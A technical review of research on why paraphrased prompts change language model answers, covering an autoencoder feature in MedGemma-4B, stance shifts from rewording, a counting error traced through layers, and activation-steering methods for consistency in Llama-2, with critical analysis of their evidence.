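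A value of zero can also be misleading, because these autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, even if it falls just short. In a different type of autoencoder, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found features that narrowly qualified as active for a sentence but were inactive for a paraphrase.

### Feature 3818 in MedGemma-4B

Sadanandan and Behzadan report in their March 2026 paper on LoRA training that only 0.16% of pairs in standard evaluation sets flip. To collect enough flips to study, they searched MedGemma-4B's answers about X-rays from one Boston hospital for pairs with a clear "yes" to one wording, a clear "no" to the other and an embedding similarity above 0.95. They call the resulting 158 flips FlipBank. They chose another 200 pairs to test their LoRA training because those pairs' original margins were close to zero.

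Sadanandan and Behzadan's 0.16% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. At that rate it would take almost 100,000 pairs to find 158 flips, but the April 2026 version of *PSF-Med* has only 8,938 pairs for that hospital. That version also gives the flip rate for individual paraphrases as 4.8% in one place and 6.7% in another. An earlier version of the benchmark may have been larger and easier. In any case, FlipBank contains only flips, so it can't show how often the same internal change occurs without one.

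For each FlipBank case, they ran the autoencoder at the last token of both wordings and looked for the features that changed most. Feature 3818 stood out in the pleural effusion example:

| | "Is there pleural effusion?" | "Is pleural fluid present?" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 8.75 | −0.625 |
| Feature 3818 | 0 | 268 |

They then patched this one feature. If w is its direction, the patched vector for the paraphrase is

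h(patched) = h(paraphrase) − 268 × w

The patch raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, so the answer returned to "Yes". This recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 points lost, or 28%. Patching ten randomly chosen features that had hardly changed between the wordings recovered 8% on average.

The return to "Yes" is weak evidence because the paraphrase's margin was so close to zero that recovering 7% of the shift was enough, and even the average control patch would have done that. Feature 3818 moving the margin more than three times as far as the controls is stronger evidence. But those controls are odd, since subtracting a tiny change should have almost no effect. A fairer test would subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction. Even if Feature 3818 accounts for the whole 28%, most of the shift remains unexplained.

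### What does the feature respond to?

To find out, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked about a single X-ray showing a pneumothorax, with four prompts of each type.

| Type of question | Example | Average value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?" | 344.5 | 302 to 386 |
| Exclusion | "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Uncertainty | "Might there be pneumothorax?" | 169.5 | 0 to 282 |
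| Similar length, different grammar | | 296.0 | 272 to 342 |

They concluded that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. They rejected formality as the explanation because the informal "Does this show pneumothorax?" gave 296 and the more formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" gave 0.

However, "Is there pleural effusion?" is plainly about presence, and the feature did not activate on it. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the grammar of the two effusion questions may explain this, but their control experiment produced similar exceptions. The experiment used 30 pairs of paraphrases that the model answered consistently, and the feature's activation changed in three of them. In a pair about pneumothorax, it went from 144 to 129. In the other two pairs, it was 0 for "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" and 185 for "Can you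 see any lumps in the lungs?", and 0 for "Is there evidence of mass?" and 140 for "Can you see a tumor?"

The control pairs show that the feature usually stays the same when the answer does. Its average change was 11.3, compared with 268 in the pleural effusion example. But two control pairs had large changes and kept the same answer, so a large change in the feature isn't enough by itself to flip the answer. The feature was also zero for the two "evidence of" questions, which contradicts the presence explanation. The grid used only one finding, pneumothorax, and the feature may respond differently to questions about other findings.

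The April paper again labels the feature as formality. It reports values of 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and 0 to 50 for "Can you see X?" and "Does this show X?", where X is a finding. In one comparison, "Is cardiomegaly present?" (an enlarged heart) scored 312 and "Big heart?" scored 23. But the March paper reported 296 for a "Does this show" question, 140 and 185 for "Can you see" questions, and 0 for two "Is there evidence of" questions. Neither label fits all the published values. The feature responds to some aspect of the phrasing, perhaps in combination with the finding, but it isn't clear which aspect.

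### Does removing the feature prevent flips?

The feature can affect answers even if its label is wrong. The April paper reports patching results for all 158 FlipBank cases. On average, the patch recovered 44.8% of the margin shift. It recovered more than half in 62 cases and less than a quarter in 43. The original answer returned in only 23 cases (15%). In cases with low recovery, the feature had tended to change less.

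As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan patched 158 pairs with consistent answers, and the margin moved by only 0.03 on average. This result is limited evidence because the feature may rarely change in such pairs, which would leave the patch almost nothing to subtract.

A more useful test is clamping, which sets the feature to zero on every question:

h(clamped) = h − f(3818) × w

where f(3818) is the feature's value on that question. Patching needs the activations from the original wording, but clamping needs only the question that the user asked. It is closely related to activation steering, except that the amount it subtracts depends on the input. The table shows results for 4,407 questions about the Boston X-rays. Here a question counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer.

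| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| A similarly active feature, unrelated to flips, set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Questions rewritten in a standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and questions rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% |

The feature therefore causes some flips. Clamping a similarly active feature had almost no effect, so strong activity alone doesn't explain the result. With the original feature clamped, the model's answer changed slightly more often when Sadanandan and Behzadan substituted another patient's image (32.4% of the time, up from 30.8%), so the model didn't become more consistent by ignoring the X-rays. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, clamping the original feature reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

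Clamping Feature 3818 reduced the flip rate in the Boston set by 31%, leaving more than two-thirds of the flips. Other features are also involved. Four others changed strongly between paraphrases, and clamping each one reduced the flip rate by at least 18%.

The evidence that layer 17 is special is weaker. According to the April paper, the feature predicted flips best there, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. But autoencoders for different layers normally have separate lists of features, so feature 3818 at layer 10 would be unrelated to feature 3818 at layer 17. If Sadanandan and Behzadan instead applied layer 17's autoencoder to the other layers, it would fit them less well, which alone could create the peak at layer 17.

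*StateSwap* (2026) compared prompts that asked Qwen-2.5-7B to support options in a multiple-choice question with prompts that asked it to eliminate them. The two types were largely mixed together in the early layers, clearly separated in the middle layers and less clearly separated near the end. These prompts ask for different things, so the result isn't evidence about paraphrases, but it makes it more plausible that the middle layers distinguish presence from exclusion.

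### Sentence structure and political stance

Paraphrases can change a model's stated opinions as well as its answers to questions that have right answers, such as those about X-rays. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models to rate 239 policy statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry."

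They rewrote the statements in six ways. Two reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable". The other four were meant to preserve the meaning: switching between active and passive, replacing "request" with "make a request for", and moving the emphasis with sentences beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that…" or "What the organizers…".

Each model answered every prompt 30 times with random sampling. Gemma-3-4B's repeated answers to one prompt typically differed by 0.24 to 0.42 points on the seven-point scale. Meaning-preserving rewrites shifted its average rating by 0.63 to 1.23 points, so random sampling can't account for the whole effect. The smallest shifts came from phrases like "make a request for". When Huang and colleagues combined two meaning-preserving rewrites, Gemma-3-4B changed sides on 12.6% to 16.1% of the statements on which it took a clear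 position both times. The larger Gemma-3-12B changed sides on at most 1.9%, but it took clear positions much less often.

Some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning slightly. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they should be able to request only the certificate. Huang and colleagues checked every rewrite by hand but acknowledge that small differences may remain.

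They then looked for the layers where patching restored the original rating. At each layer, they separately patched the attention output, the MLP output and the layer's complete output, always at the last token of the prompt. Because the model gives seven probabilities instead of a yes-or-no margin, they measured recovery as

R = 1 − W(original, patched) / W(original, rewritten)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far along the scale. If the original gets a certain 6, the rewrite a certain 3 and the patched run a certain 5, the distances are 1 and 3, and R is 0.67.

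Patching the complete outputs of middle-to-late layers restored the ratings best. Patching only the attention or MLP output was much less effective, as expected, since each is only one part of the running sum.

This experiment is good evidence about when the relevant information reaches the last token, but weak evidence about where the difference begins. Every prompt ended with the same word, "Score:", so in the earliest layers the last token's vector contains little about the statement, and patching it can't do much. In the final layer, patching that vector has to restore the rating. Recovery would therefore rise from low to complete even if the two prompts were about different policies. Huang and colleagues point out that they found places where patching is sufficient to restore the rating, and did not identify where the difference originates.

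Huang and colleagues also found similar patterns for rewrites that preserved the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, and infer that both affect the rating through largely the same late mechanism. That may be true, but any two differences would produce broadly similar curves in this test. The evidence on meaning-preserving rewrites is limited to the two smallest models, because the larger ones produced too few changes to analyse. The patching results for reversed statements come from pairs where the model had correctly changed its stance, so they aren't about inconsistency.

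### Five ways to ask for a count

Following one task through the layers can show more about how a wrong answer forms. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, a list containing "apple" ten times and asked for the count in five ways. The middle columns show the top-ranked number under the logit lens at the input to layer 26 and after that layer's MLP.

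| Instruction | Entering layer 26 | After its MLP | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times 'apple' appears in this list" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word 'apple' appear in the following list" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The list first, then "How many times does 'apple' appear?" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences of 'apple' in this sequence" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| "Count 'apple' in" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

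The model reached its wrong answers in at least two ways. With the first instruction, the correct number was ahead until the MLP in layer 26 replaced it with 14. With the third and fifth, 8 was already ahead before that layer. With the "Tally" instruction, 8 was also ahead at that point, but the model still answered 10, so something in the last two layers must have corrected it.

For the two instructions where 10 was ahead going into layer 26, Venkatesh measured how far the MLP pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The push was 1.75 for "Count the number" and 1.06 for "How many times does the word", but it changed only one of the answers. 10 may have had a larger lead over 14 with the second instruction, which a table of top numbers wouldn't show. Venkatesh concludes that the cause of the difference lies before layer 26.

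Removing this MLP's output didn't fix the answer, which stayed at 14. When Venkatesh replaced the output with its average from prompts listing different words, the answer became 11. The MLP therefore contributes to the error but isn't the whole cause.

Venkatesh also argues that the model represents the correct count throughout its layers. Linear probes predicted the count almost perfectly from the early and middle layers, and still well from the last one. But Venkatesh trained the probes on prompts in which every extra "apple" also made the prompt longer, so their predictions could have relied on length instead of count. To separate the two, Venkatesh would have to vary the length while keeping the number of apples fixed.

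Each instruction had only one prompt, and running it with ten random seeds added no information because greedy decoding gives the same answer each time. The instructions also differed in where the list appeared and how the number was requested. The results show that different wordings can fail in different ways, but not how common each kind of failure is.

### Where the studies place the difference

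The studies locate the difference at different depths, partly because their methods detect different things.

| Study | Where the difference appears | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Middle of the network (layer 17 of 34) | Removing one feature |
| Huang and colleagues | Middle to late layers, at the last token | Patching complete layer outputs |
| Venkatesh | Layer 26 of 28, with a cause further upstream | Logit lens and removing an MLP's output |
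| *Hallucination-R1* | Late layers | Logit lens |

These results are compatible. The model represents the two wordings differently from the first layer onward. It turns some of that difference into a distinction that affects its answer, and the late layers turn that distinction into a preference for a particular token. The logit lens mainly detects this last stage, while Sadanandan and Behzadan's feature may belong to the second.

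Most of the difference in wording seems to fade as the model processes the prompt through its layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) tested whether the changes that a prompt produces in a model's activations carry over to paraphrases of the prompt. In LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, they carried over best in the deeper layers, while the earlier layers were more sensitive to the exact phrasing. For a paraphrase to change the answer, some effect of the wording would then have to persist through the deeper layers, or a small remaining effect would have to be enough to change the outcome when two answers were nearly tied.

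*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared written instructions with worked examples of the same task and found that both kinds of prompt use some of the same attention heads, whose outputs describe the task in words. How strongly a prompt activated these heads explained differences in performance, and some failures occurred because the prompt also activated a competing task. The paper did not compare paraphrases, but if they work similarly, a difference between two wordings could survive because they use the same components to different degrees. That would fit MedGemma-4B, where several features each account for part of the flips.

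All four studies in the table support the view that a paraphrase can change the answer without destroying the information needed for the original one. None traces a difference in wording from the first layer to a flipped answer, so where the decisive difference begins is still unknown. The best place to intervene may not be where the difference is easiest to see. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained LoRA adapters in different parts of MedGemma-4B. Adapters in layers 15 to 19, which they had chosen because of Feature 3818, reduced the differences in margin by 80%, while adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced them by 86%.

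## How does steering for consistency work, and what did the experiments find?

Sadanandan and Behzadan reduced flips in MedGemma-4B by setting one feature to zero, but activation steering usually adds a vector to the model's activations. Researchers compute the vector in advance and add it on every prompt, without changing the model's weights. The direct evidence that adding a vector can make answers to reworded prompts agree comes from two studies of Llama-2-7B-Chat by overlapping teams. Both build on earlier methods for steering a model's tone, topic or truthfulness.

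### Steering with a difference between activations

One early method is Activation Addition, or ActAdd. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract the activations at one layer:

v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

Steering then adds c × v to the activations of another prompt at the same layer, where c sets the strength. Without steering, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, a vector for weddings raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

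Any two prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the intended contrast, and a vector built from one pair includes all of those differences. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used questions with two answer options, one of which showed the behaviour they wanted to control. They ran each question twice, once with each option's letter at the end, and computed

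v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, letter showing the behaviour) − a(question, other letter)]

where a is the activation at the letter and n is the number of questions. Since the two prompts differ only in the last letter, most other influences cancel out. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, adding the vector for hallucination raised the average probability of the made-up answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The vector for sycophancy failed on the same kind of test, since adding it changed the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

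Inconsistency is harder to capture in a vector than love or hallucination. A single text can be loving, but inconsistency is a relation between the answers to two prompts. The first consistency method used ideas from two other steering techniques to address this problem.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) chose where to steer by training a linear probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. They then shifted the outputs of only the heads whose probes were most accurate. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a tuned version of the first LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA.

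Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, studied steering towards behaviours with no obvious opposite, such as writing fantasy stories. They averaged the activations over examples of the behaviour and subtracted the average over general text. Activations share a large component, b, whatever the text is about. If f is the direction for fantasy, the fantasy average is roughly f + b and the general average is roughly b, so the subtraction leaves roughly f. In one test on GPT-J, an open model, vectors meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, worked 45.7% of the time with this subtraction and 29.2% without it.

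Researchers have since refined these methods. Some newer versions transform activations without changing their magnitude, and others remove unwanted directions (*Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, 2026). Even so, steering often works less well than putting an instruction in the prompt, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026).

### SCS: steering selected attention heads

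Yang and colleagues published the first consistency method in August 2024, in the model editing study whose description of Llama-2-7B-Chat appears at the start. They named it Semantic Consistency Steering (SCS) in their next paper. It has three steps.

The first step is to collect prompt pairs. For a task such as classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-4 rewrote an instruction that began "Measure the polarity of this sentence" in 30 ways. Yang and colleagues used 24 of these to build the vector, which gave 276 pairs of prompts for each review, and kept six for testing. They ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on the pairs, labelled each pair by whether the two answers agreed, and sampled 250 consistent and 250 inconsistent pairs.

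In the second step, they looked for the components most closely related to agreement. For each attention head and MLP, they took the output at the last token of both prompts, p and q, joined the two vectors end to end, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. They trained the probe on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Probes on the earliest layers scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while the best probes were mostly between layers 11 and 32. SCS keeps the K components whose probes scored highest, and most of these were attention heads.

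The third step computes a vector for each of these components:

b = (mean output on prompts from consistent pairs) − (mean output on all prompts)

While the model runs, SCS replaces the component's output h with h + α × b, with α set to 5 in the main experiments. Because half of the sampled pairs were consistent, the overall mean lies about midway between the consistent and inconsistent means. For example, if one entry of a head's output averages 0.6 on prompts from consistent pairs and 0.2 on prompts from inconsistent pairs, the overall mean is 0.4, so b is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and SCS adds 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The shift is therefore about two and a half times the difference between the two groups' means.

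Both b and the probes use activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. That seems a sensible choice, because *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found, on other steering tasks, that the strongest vectors come from points where the model is about to produce the target behaviour.

The probe is a weaker part of the design. A linear probe on joined activations computes

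score = w·h(p) + u·h(q)

and compares the score with a threshold. It can add up evidence from the two prompts but can't check whether they match. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the model is going to answer "positive" and −1 when it is going to answer "negative", which is exactly the information needed to tell whether two answers agree. The two kinds of consistent pair, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), get scores of w + u and −w − u, which average zero. The two kinds of inconsistent pair get w − u and u − w, which also average zero. No threshold can then put both consistent kinds on one side and both inconsistent kinds on the other, and the best a linear probe can do is classify three of the four correctly. Li and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their probe judged one text at a time.

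This objection is an inference from the published equations, and Yang and colleagues don't discuss it. If it is right, the probes favour heads that respond to difficulties in a single prompt, such as a hard review or an odd instruction, because these make disagreement more likely whatever the other prompt is. A head that detects hard reviews would predict inconsistency without causing it, yet Yang and colleagues assume that a component whose probe predicts inconsistency well helps cause it.

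The model's answer to a prompt can match its answer to one paraphrase and differ from its answer to another, so the same prompt can belong to both groups. The vector b therefore probably captures the difference between prompts whose answers usually match those of their paraphrases and prompts whose answers often don't. That difference may partly reflect how difficult the prompts are, or which answer the model tends to give.

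### How can one vector make two answers agree?

SCS adds the same vector to every prompt. At the point where it does so, the difference between two wordings therefore stays exactly the same:

[h(q) + αb] − [h(q′) + αb] = h(q) − h(q′)

If the answers agree afterwards, either the shift moved both to the same side of the decision boundary, or the later layers reduced the difference.

Margins give the simplest illustration of the boundary explanation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) bases its model of steering on a link between steering vectors and log-odds, though it notes that precisely why steering works is unclear. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds are the margin. Suppose a vector raises every margin by 1. Two wordings with margins of +0.5 and −0.3 get different answers before steering. Afterwards their margins are +1.5 and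 +0.7, so both answers are "yes". The margins are still 0.8 apart, so the model is as sensitive to the wording as before. If the right answer is "no", steering has made both answers wrong.

The same shift can also create a flip. If both wordings got "no", with margins of −0.8 and −1.3, the shift changes the margins to +0.2 and −0.3, so the answers now disagree. A shift makes a model more consistent overall if it moves more pairs away from the boundary than onto it.

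Adding the same large vector to each question's vector could also reduce the effect of wording in later layers, because Llama-2 rescales vectors to a standard length before each layer processes them. For example, the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1.4 times as long as either vector. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6). Their difference is unchanged, but it is now only 0.18 times as long as either vector, so it is much smaller after rescaling. Differences between questions with different answers also shrink, which might be one reason very strong steering harms accuracy.

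Neither consistency study tests which explanation is right. Researchers could do so by measuring the difference in margin between paraphrases before and after steering. If that difference stays the same while the flip rate falls, steering has only moved answers away from the boundary.

### LF-Steering: boosting features

Four of the SCS researchers and two others argue in *LF-Steering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2025) that attention heads are too coarse a target. A head's output mixes many unrelated features, so shifting all of it may change things that have nothing to do with consistency. Their method instead steers individual features of a sparse autoencoder.

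They first choose one layer using probes like those in SCS, but applied to each layer's complete output. The probes scored highest in layers 17 to 32 and scored about 65% in earlier layers. They then train an autoencoder on that layer, using 850,000 public texts. The autoencoder turns each vector of 4,096 entries into 65,536 features and sets all but the 192 strongest to zero.

To find the relevant features, they collect 500 pairs of prompts in which the model answers one wording, u, correctly and its paraphrase, v, wrongly. For each feature i, they average the absolute difference between its values at the last token of the two prompts:

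g(i) = average of |z(i, u) − z(i, v)|

Here z(i, u) is the value of feature i for prompt u. LF-Steering selects features whose g(i) exceeds a threshold t = 0.1. (The formula in the paper would select almost every feature, but according to the text, g(i) must exceed t.) For a new prompt, the method adds α × g(i) to each selected feature that is already active and leaves inactive features at zero. The main experiments use α = 20.

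Suppose there are only three features, with g = (0.30, 0.04, 0.15). The first and third exceed the threshold, so their boosts are 6 and 3.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A before steering | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wording A after steering | 7.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wording B before steering | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wording B after steering | 6.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

Feature 1 is active in both wordings, so steering boosts it equally and the difference of 0.3 remains. Feature 3 is active only in wording B, so steering widens the gap from 0.4 to 3.4. The distance between the two lists of features grows from 0.5 to 3.4. Unlike SCS, LF-Steering can therefore push two paraphrases further apart at the layer where it acts. It may still help if the shared boost to feature 1 affects the answer more than the wider gap in feature 3.

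Because the formula takes an absolute value, the method can also strengthen features that accompany wrong answers. If a feature is 0.1 on every correctly answered prompt and 0.9 on every wrongly answered one, g is 0.8 and the method adds 16 to the feature. The signed difference, which CAA uses, would lower it instead. Swapping the right and wrong prompts would give the same g, so g doesn't show which wording the model answered correctly. The formula also doesn't compare these pairs with ones the model answers consistently, so it may select features that vary with any rewording, even a harmless one. These are inferences from the published formula, but they make it harder to explain why the method should improve accuracy.

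Yang and colleagues inspected some of the selected features by hand. For yes-or-no questions, they labelled one feature "looking for answer", which was active on instructions such as "passage answers the question? Respond with 'yes' or 'no'". For questions about capital cities, they labelled another "location-related questions". This second label is weak evidence of what the feature represents, because every prompt in the dataset asks about a capital city and almost any active feature would seem related to location. If the first label is right, LF-Steering may work partly by strengthening the model's representation of the task, which all paraphrases of an instruction share.

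### Results on five datasets

Both studies use the same five datasets. RobustBOOLQ contains yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. In RobustSST2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in RobustMRPC, it decides whether two news sentences mean the same thing. In these three datasets, only the task instruction changes between prompts. The other two contain paraphrased factual questions about which sport someone plays and which city is a capital.

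The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first three datasets, the number after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions (lower is better). For the last two, the number after the slash is the average cosine similarity between answers to paraphrases (higher is better). Yang and colleagues ran ActAdd and CAA for the LF-Steering study, with vectors built from the same datasets. The fine-tuning results come from the SCS study.

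| Method | RobustBOOLQ | RobustSST2 | RobustMRPC | Sport | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 ± 10.6 | 85.7 ± 4.9 | 67.2 ± 5.4 | 50.8 / 0.79 | 73.3 / 0.73 |
| ActAdd | 55.7 ± 11.6 | 89.4 ± 4.5 | 49.5 ± 17.4 | 57.3 / 0.79 | 73.8 / 0.79 |
| CAA | 53.9 ± 9.6 | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 68.4 ± 4.8 | 53.8 / 0.79 | 75.0 / 0.81 |
| SCS | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 68.6 ± 4.5 | 53.2 / 0.80 | 74.4 / 0.77 |
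| LF-Steering | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 90.1 ± 3.1 | 68.4 ± 4.4 | 64.4 / 0.78 | 75.2 / 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.8 ± 3.9 | 91.4 ± 1.9 | 80.1 ± 2.4 | 74.0 / 0.95 | 70.9 / 0.91 |

SCS improved both measures on every dataset, though often only slightly. LF-Steering improved accuracy on all five and did much better than SCS on RobustBOOLQ and the sport questions. On the sport questions, it raised accuracy by nearly 14 points, but the answers became slightly less similar, so the model was no more consistent. ActAdd beat SCS in accuracy on the sport questions but lost almost 18 points on RobustMRPC, because the quality of a vector made from a single pair of prompts depends heavily on luck.

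RobustBOOLQ has by far the largest drop in standard deviation, so the case for steering depends heavily on it. But the unsteered model's score is strangely low at 46.4%, which is worse than random guessing. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that "yes" is the right answer to 62.3% of the training questions in the original dataset. A program that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent. If the 1,000 RobustBOOLQ test cases are similar to those training questions, it would also score higher than both the unsteered model and SCS, and LF-Steering would beat it by only four points.

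A vector that only pushed the model towards "yes" could thus raise both accuracy and consistency on this dataset. Alternatively, the unsteered model may often have failed to answer with a plain "yes" or "no", and steering may have made it follow the format. A feature labelled "looking for answer" would fit that explanation. Neither study reports how often the model answered "yes", "no" or something else. Those figures would help distinguish these possibilities from a real improvement in reading the passage.

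Always giving the same answer may also explain the results on RobustMRPC. *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark suite that includes the original MRPC data, reports F1 alongside accuracy because 68% of the pairs have the same meaning. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that the MRPC development set has 408 items, 68.4% of them in one class. RobustMRPC also has 408 test cases. If they are the same items, always answering "same meaning" gets 279 of them right, or 68.38%. LF-Steering and CAA both scored exactly 68.38%. That could be a coincidence, which would be easy to check by looking at whether the steered model ever gave the other answer.

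The gains on RobustSST2 can't come from the model always giving the same answer. *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports that the original test data contain 444 positive and 428 negative reviews, so always answering "positive" would score about 51%. But SCS reduced the standard deviation by only a third of a point, and the unsteered model was already 85.7% accurate on RobustSST2.

### How the test cases were chosen

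To choose test prompts for the three classification datasets, Yang and colleagues ran the model on each item with all six test instructions. If all six answers agreed, they kept one prompt at random. If the answers differed, they kept one prompt for each different answer. They wanted to include hard cases, but this selection makes comparisons with the unsteered model unreliable.

Suppose the model classifies a review correctly with five of the six instructions, or 83% of them. The test keeps one prompt that the model got right and one that it got wrong, so the model scores 50% on this review. Now suppose the model is changed so that it still fails on exactly one instruction, but one picked at random from all six. It would now score 83% on average on the same two prompts. The improvement comes entirely from the selection, which fixed the original model's score at 50% but not the changed model's.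 If the model instead gets a review right with only one instruction, picking that instruction at random would lower the score from 50% to 17% on average. The bias could therefore make steering look better or worse, depending on whether the model was mostly right or mostly wrong on the items where its answers differed.

This selection also affects the standard deviations, because different instructions get different items. If the items are spread evenly over the six instructions, RobustMRPC has 68 per instruction. Even if wording had no effect, accuracy would differ between instructions because some would happen to get easier items. For an accuracy of A and k items per instruction, the standard deviation expected from chance is √(A(1−A)/k).

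| Dataset | Items per instruction | Expected from chance | Unsteered | SCS | LF-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 167 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| RobustSST2 | 145 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| RobustMRPC | 68 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

If this reading of the method is right, wording has no measurable effect on the unsteered model on RobustMRPC, so there was nothing for steering to reduce. On RobustBOOLQ, the unsteered model's accuracy varies across instructions far more than expected by chance, and LF-Steering reduces that variation to the level expected by chance. This is the best evidence in either study that steering can reduce the effect of different instructions. However, average accuracy can be equal across instructions even when individual answers change, and neither study reports how often this happens.

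A standard deviation estimated from only six instructions is also typically off by about a third. The difference between 4.9 and 4.5 on RobustSST2 therefore means very little, and even the drop from 10.6 to 5.1 on RobustBOOLQ is uncertain.

### Does it matter where and how the model is steered?

If the methods work for the reasons their designers give, steering in a random place should not help. Each study tested this on one dataset.

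| Dataset | Change to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RobustMRPC | None | 67.2 ± 5.4 |
| | SCS | 68.6 ± 4.5 |
| | SCS with random components | 61.5 ± 10.9 |
| | SCS with a random direction | 64.5 ± 6.2 |
| RobustBOOLQ | None | 46.4 ± 10.6 |
| | LF-Steering | 66.4 ± 3.4 |
| | LF-Steering at a random layer | 58.4 ± 8.0 |
| | LF-Steering with random features | 51.1 ± 16.6 |
| | Steering the layer's vector without the autoencoder | 50.5 ± 9.1 |

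For SCS, random choices of components and direction made the model less accurate and less consistent than no steering. The selected components and direction are therefore at least less harmful than random ones. Yang and colleagues drew the random direction from a normal distribution but don't say whether they matched its length to that of the SCS vector. This matters because a longer vector would do more damage whatever its direction.

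LF-Steering raised accuracy by 12 points at a random layer, compared with 20 at the chosen layer, and was still slightly more accurate than SCS. The choice of layer therefore matters less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Similarly, in MedGemma-4B, LoRA adapters worked at least as well outside the layers that Sadanandan and Behzadan had singled out. The choice of features seems to matter more, since random features raised accuracy by only 4.7 points and made it vary much more between instructions. Each control has only one reported result, so it isn't clear how much the figures would change with another random layer or set of features.

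Replacing the autoencoder's features with the raw entries of the layer's vector removed most of the benefit, which supports using an autoencoder. But the two versions differed by less than four points in accuracy on RobustSST2, RobustMRPC and the capitals.

The strength and the number of steered components also matter. On RobustSST2, SCS was most accurate with 25 components and got worse with 35 or more. The results for different strengths were:

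| α | RobustSST2 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 85.66 ± 4.88 |
| 1 | 89.90 ± 4.54 |
| 3 | 89.90 ± 2.98 |
| 5 | 89.90 ± 4.54 |
| 7 | 88.53 ± 5.09 |
| 9 | 83.48 ± 7.50 |

It is suspicious that the model gets exactly the same number of answers right at three different strengths, and that the standard deviation falls at α = 3 and returns to exactly its old value at α = 5. Some of these entries may be copying errors. But Yang and colleagues used α = 5 in their main results although α = 3 looked better, so they don't seem to have picked the strength to make the method look good.

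LF-Steering worked over a wider range of strengths. On RobustBOOLQ, it improved both measures at every strength from 5 to 50, although the improvement peaked below 50. At thresholds of 0.25 or more, it selected too few features and lost much of the gain.

### Fine-tuning and computing cost

The SCS study also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 examples per task, the same number SCS used, with the task instructions paraphrased. Fine-tuning was more consistent than SCS on all five datasets and more accurate on four. On RobustBOOLQ, fine-tuning scored 81.8%, compared with 57.5% for SCS. LF-Steering later narrowed that gap to 15 points. Its standard deviation was 3.4, compared with 3.9 for fine-tuning, which is too small a difference to mean much.

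The exception was the capital-city questions, where fine-tuning raised the similarity of answers from 0.73 to 0.91 but lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 70.9%.

Part of fine-tuning's advantage probably comes from learning the task itself rather than from handling rewording better. Its training examples include the correct answers, while SCS uses only information about which pairs of answers agreed. The jump from 67.2% to 80.1% on RobustMRPC suggests that the fine-tuned model did learn the task. A user who has 500 correct answers and wants accuracy would still do better to fine-tune on them.

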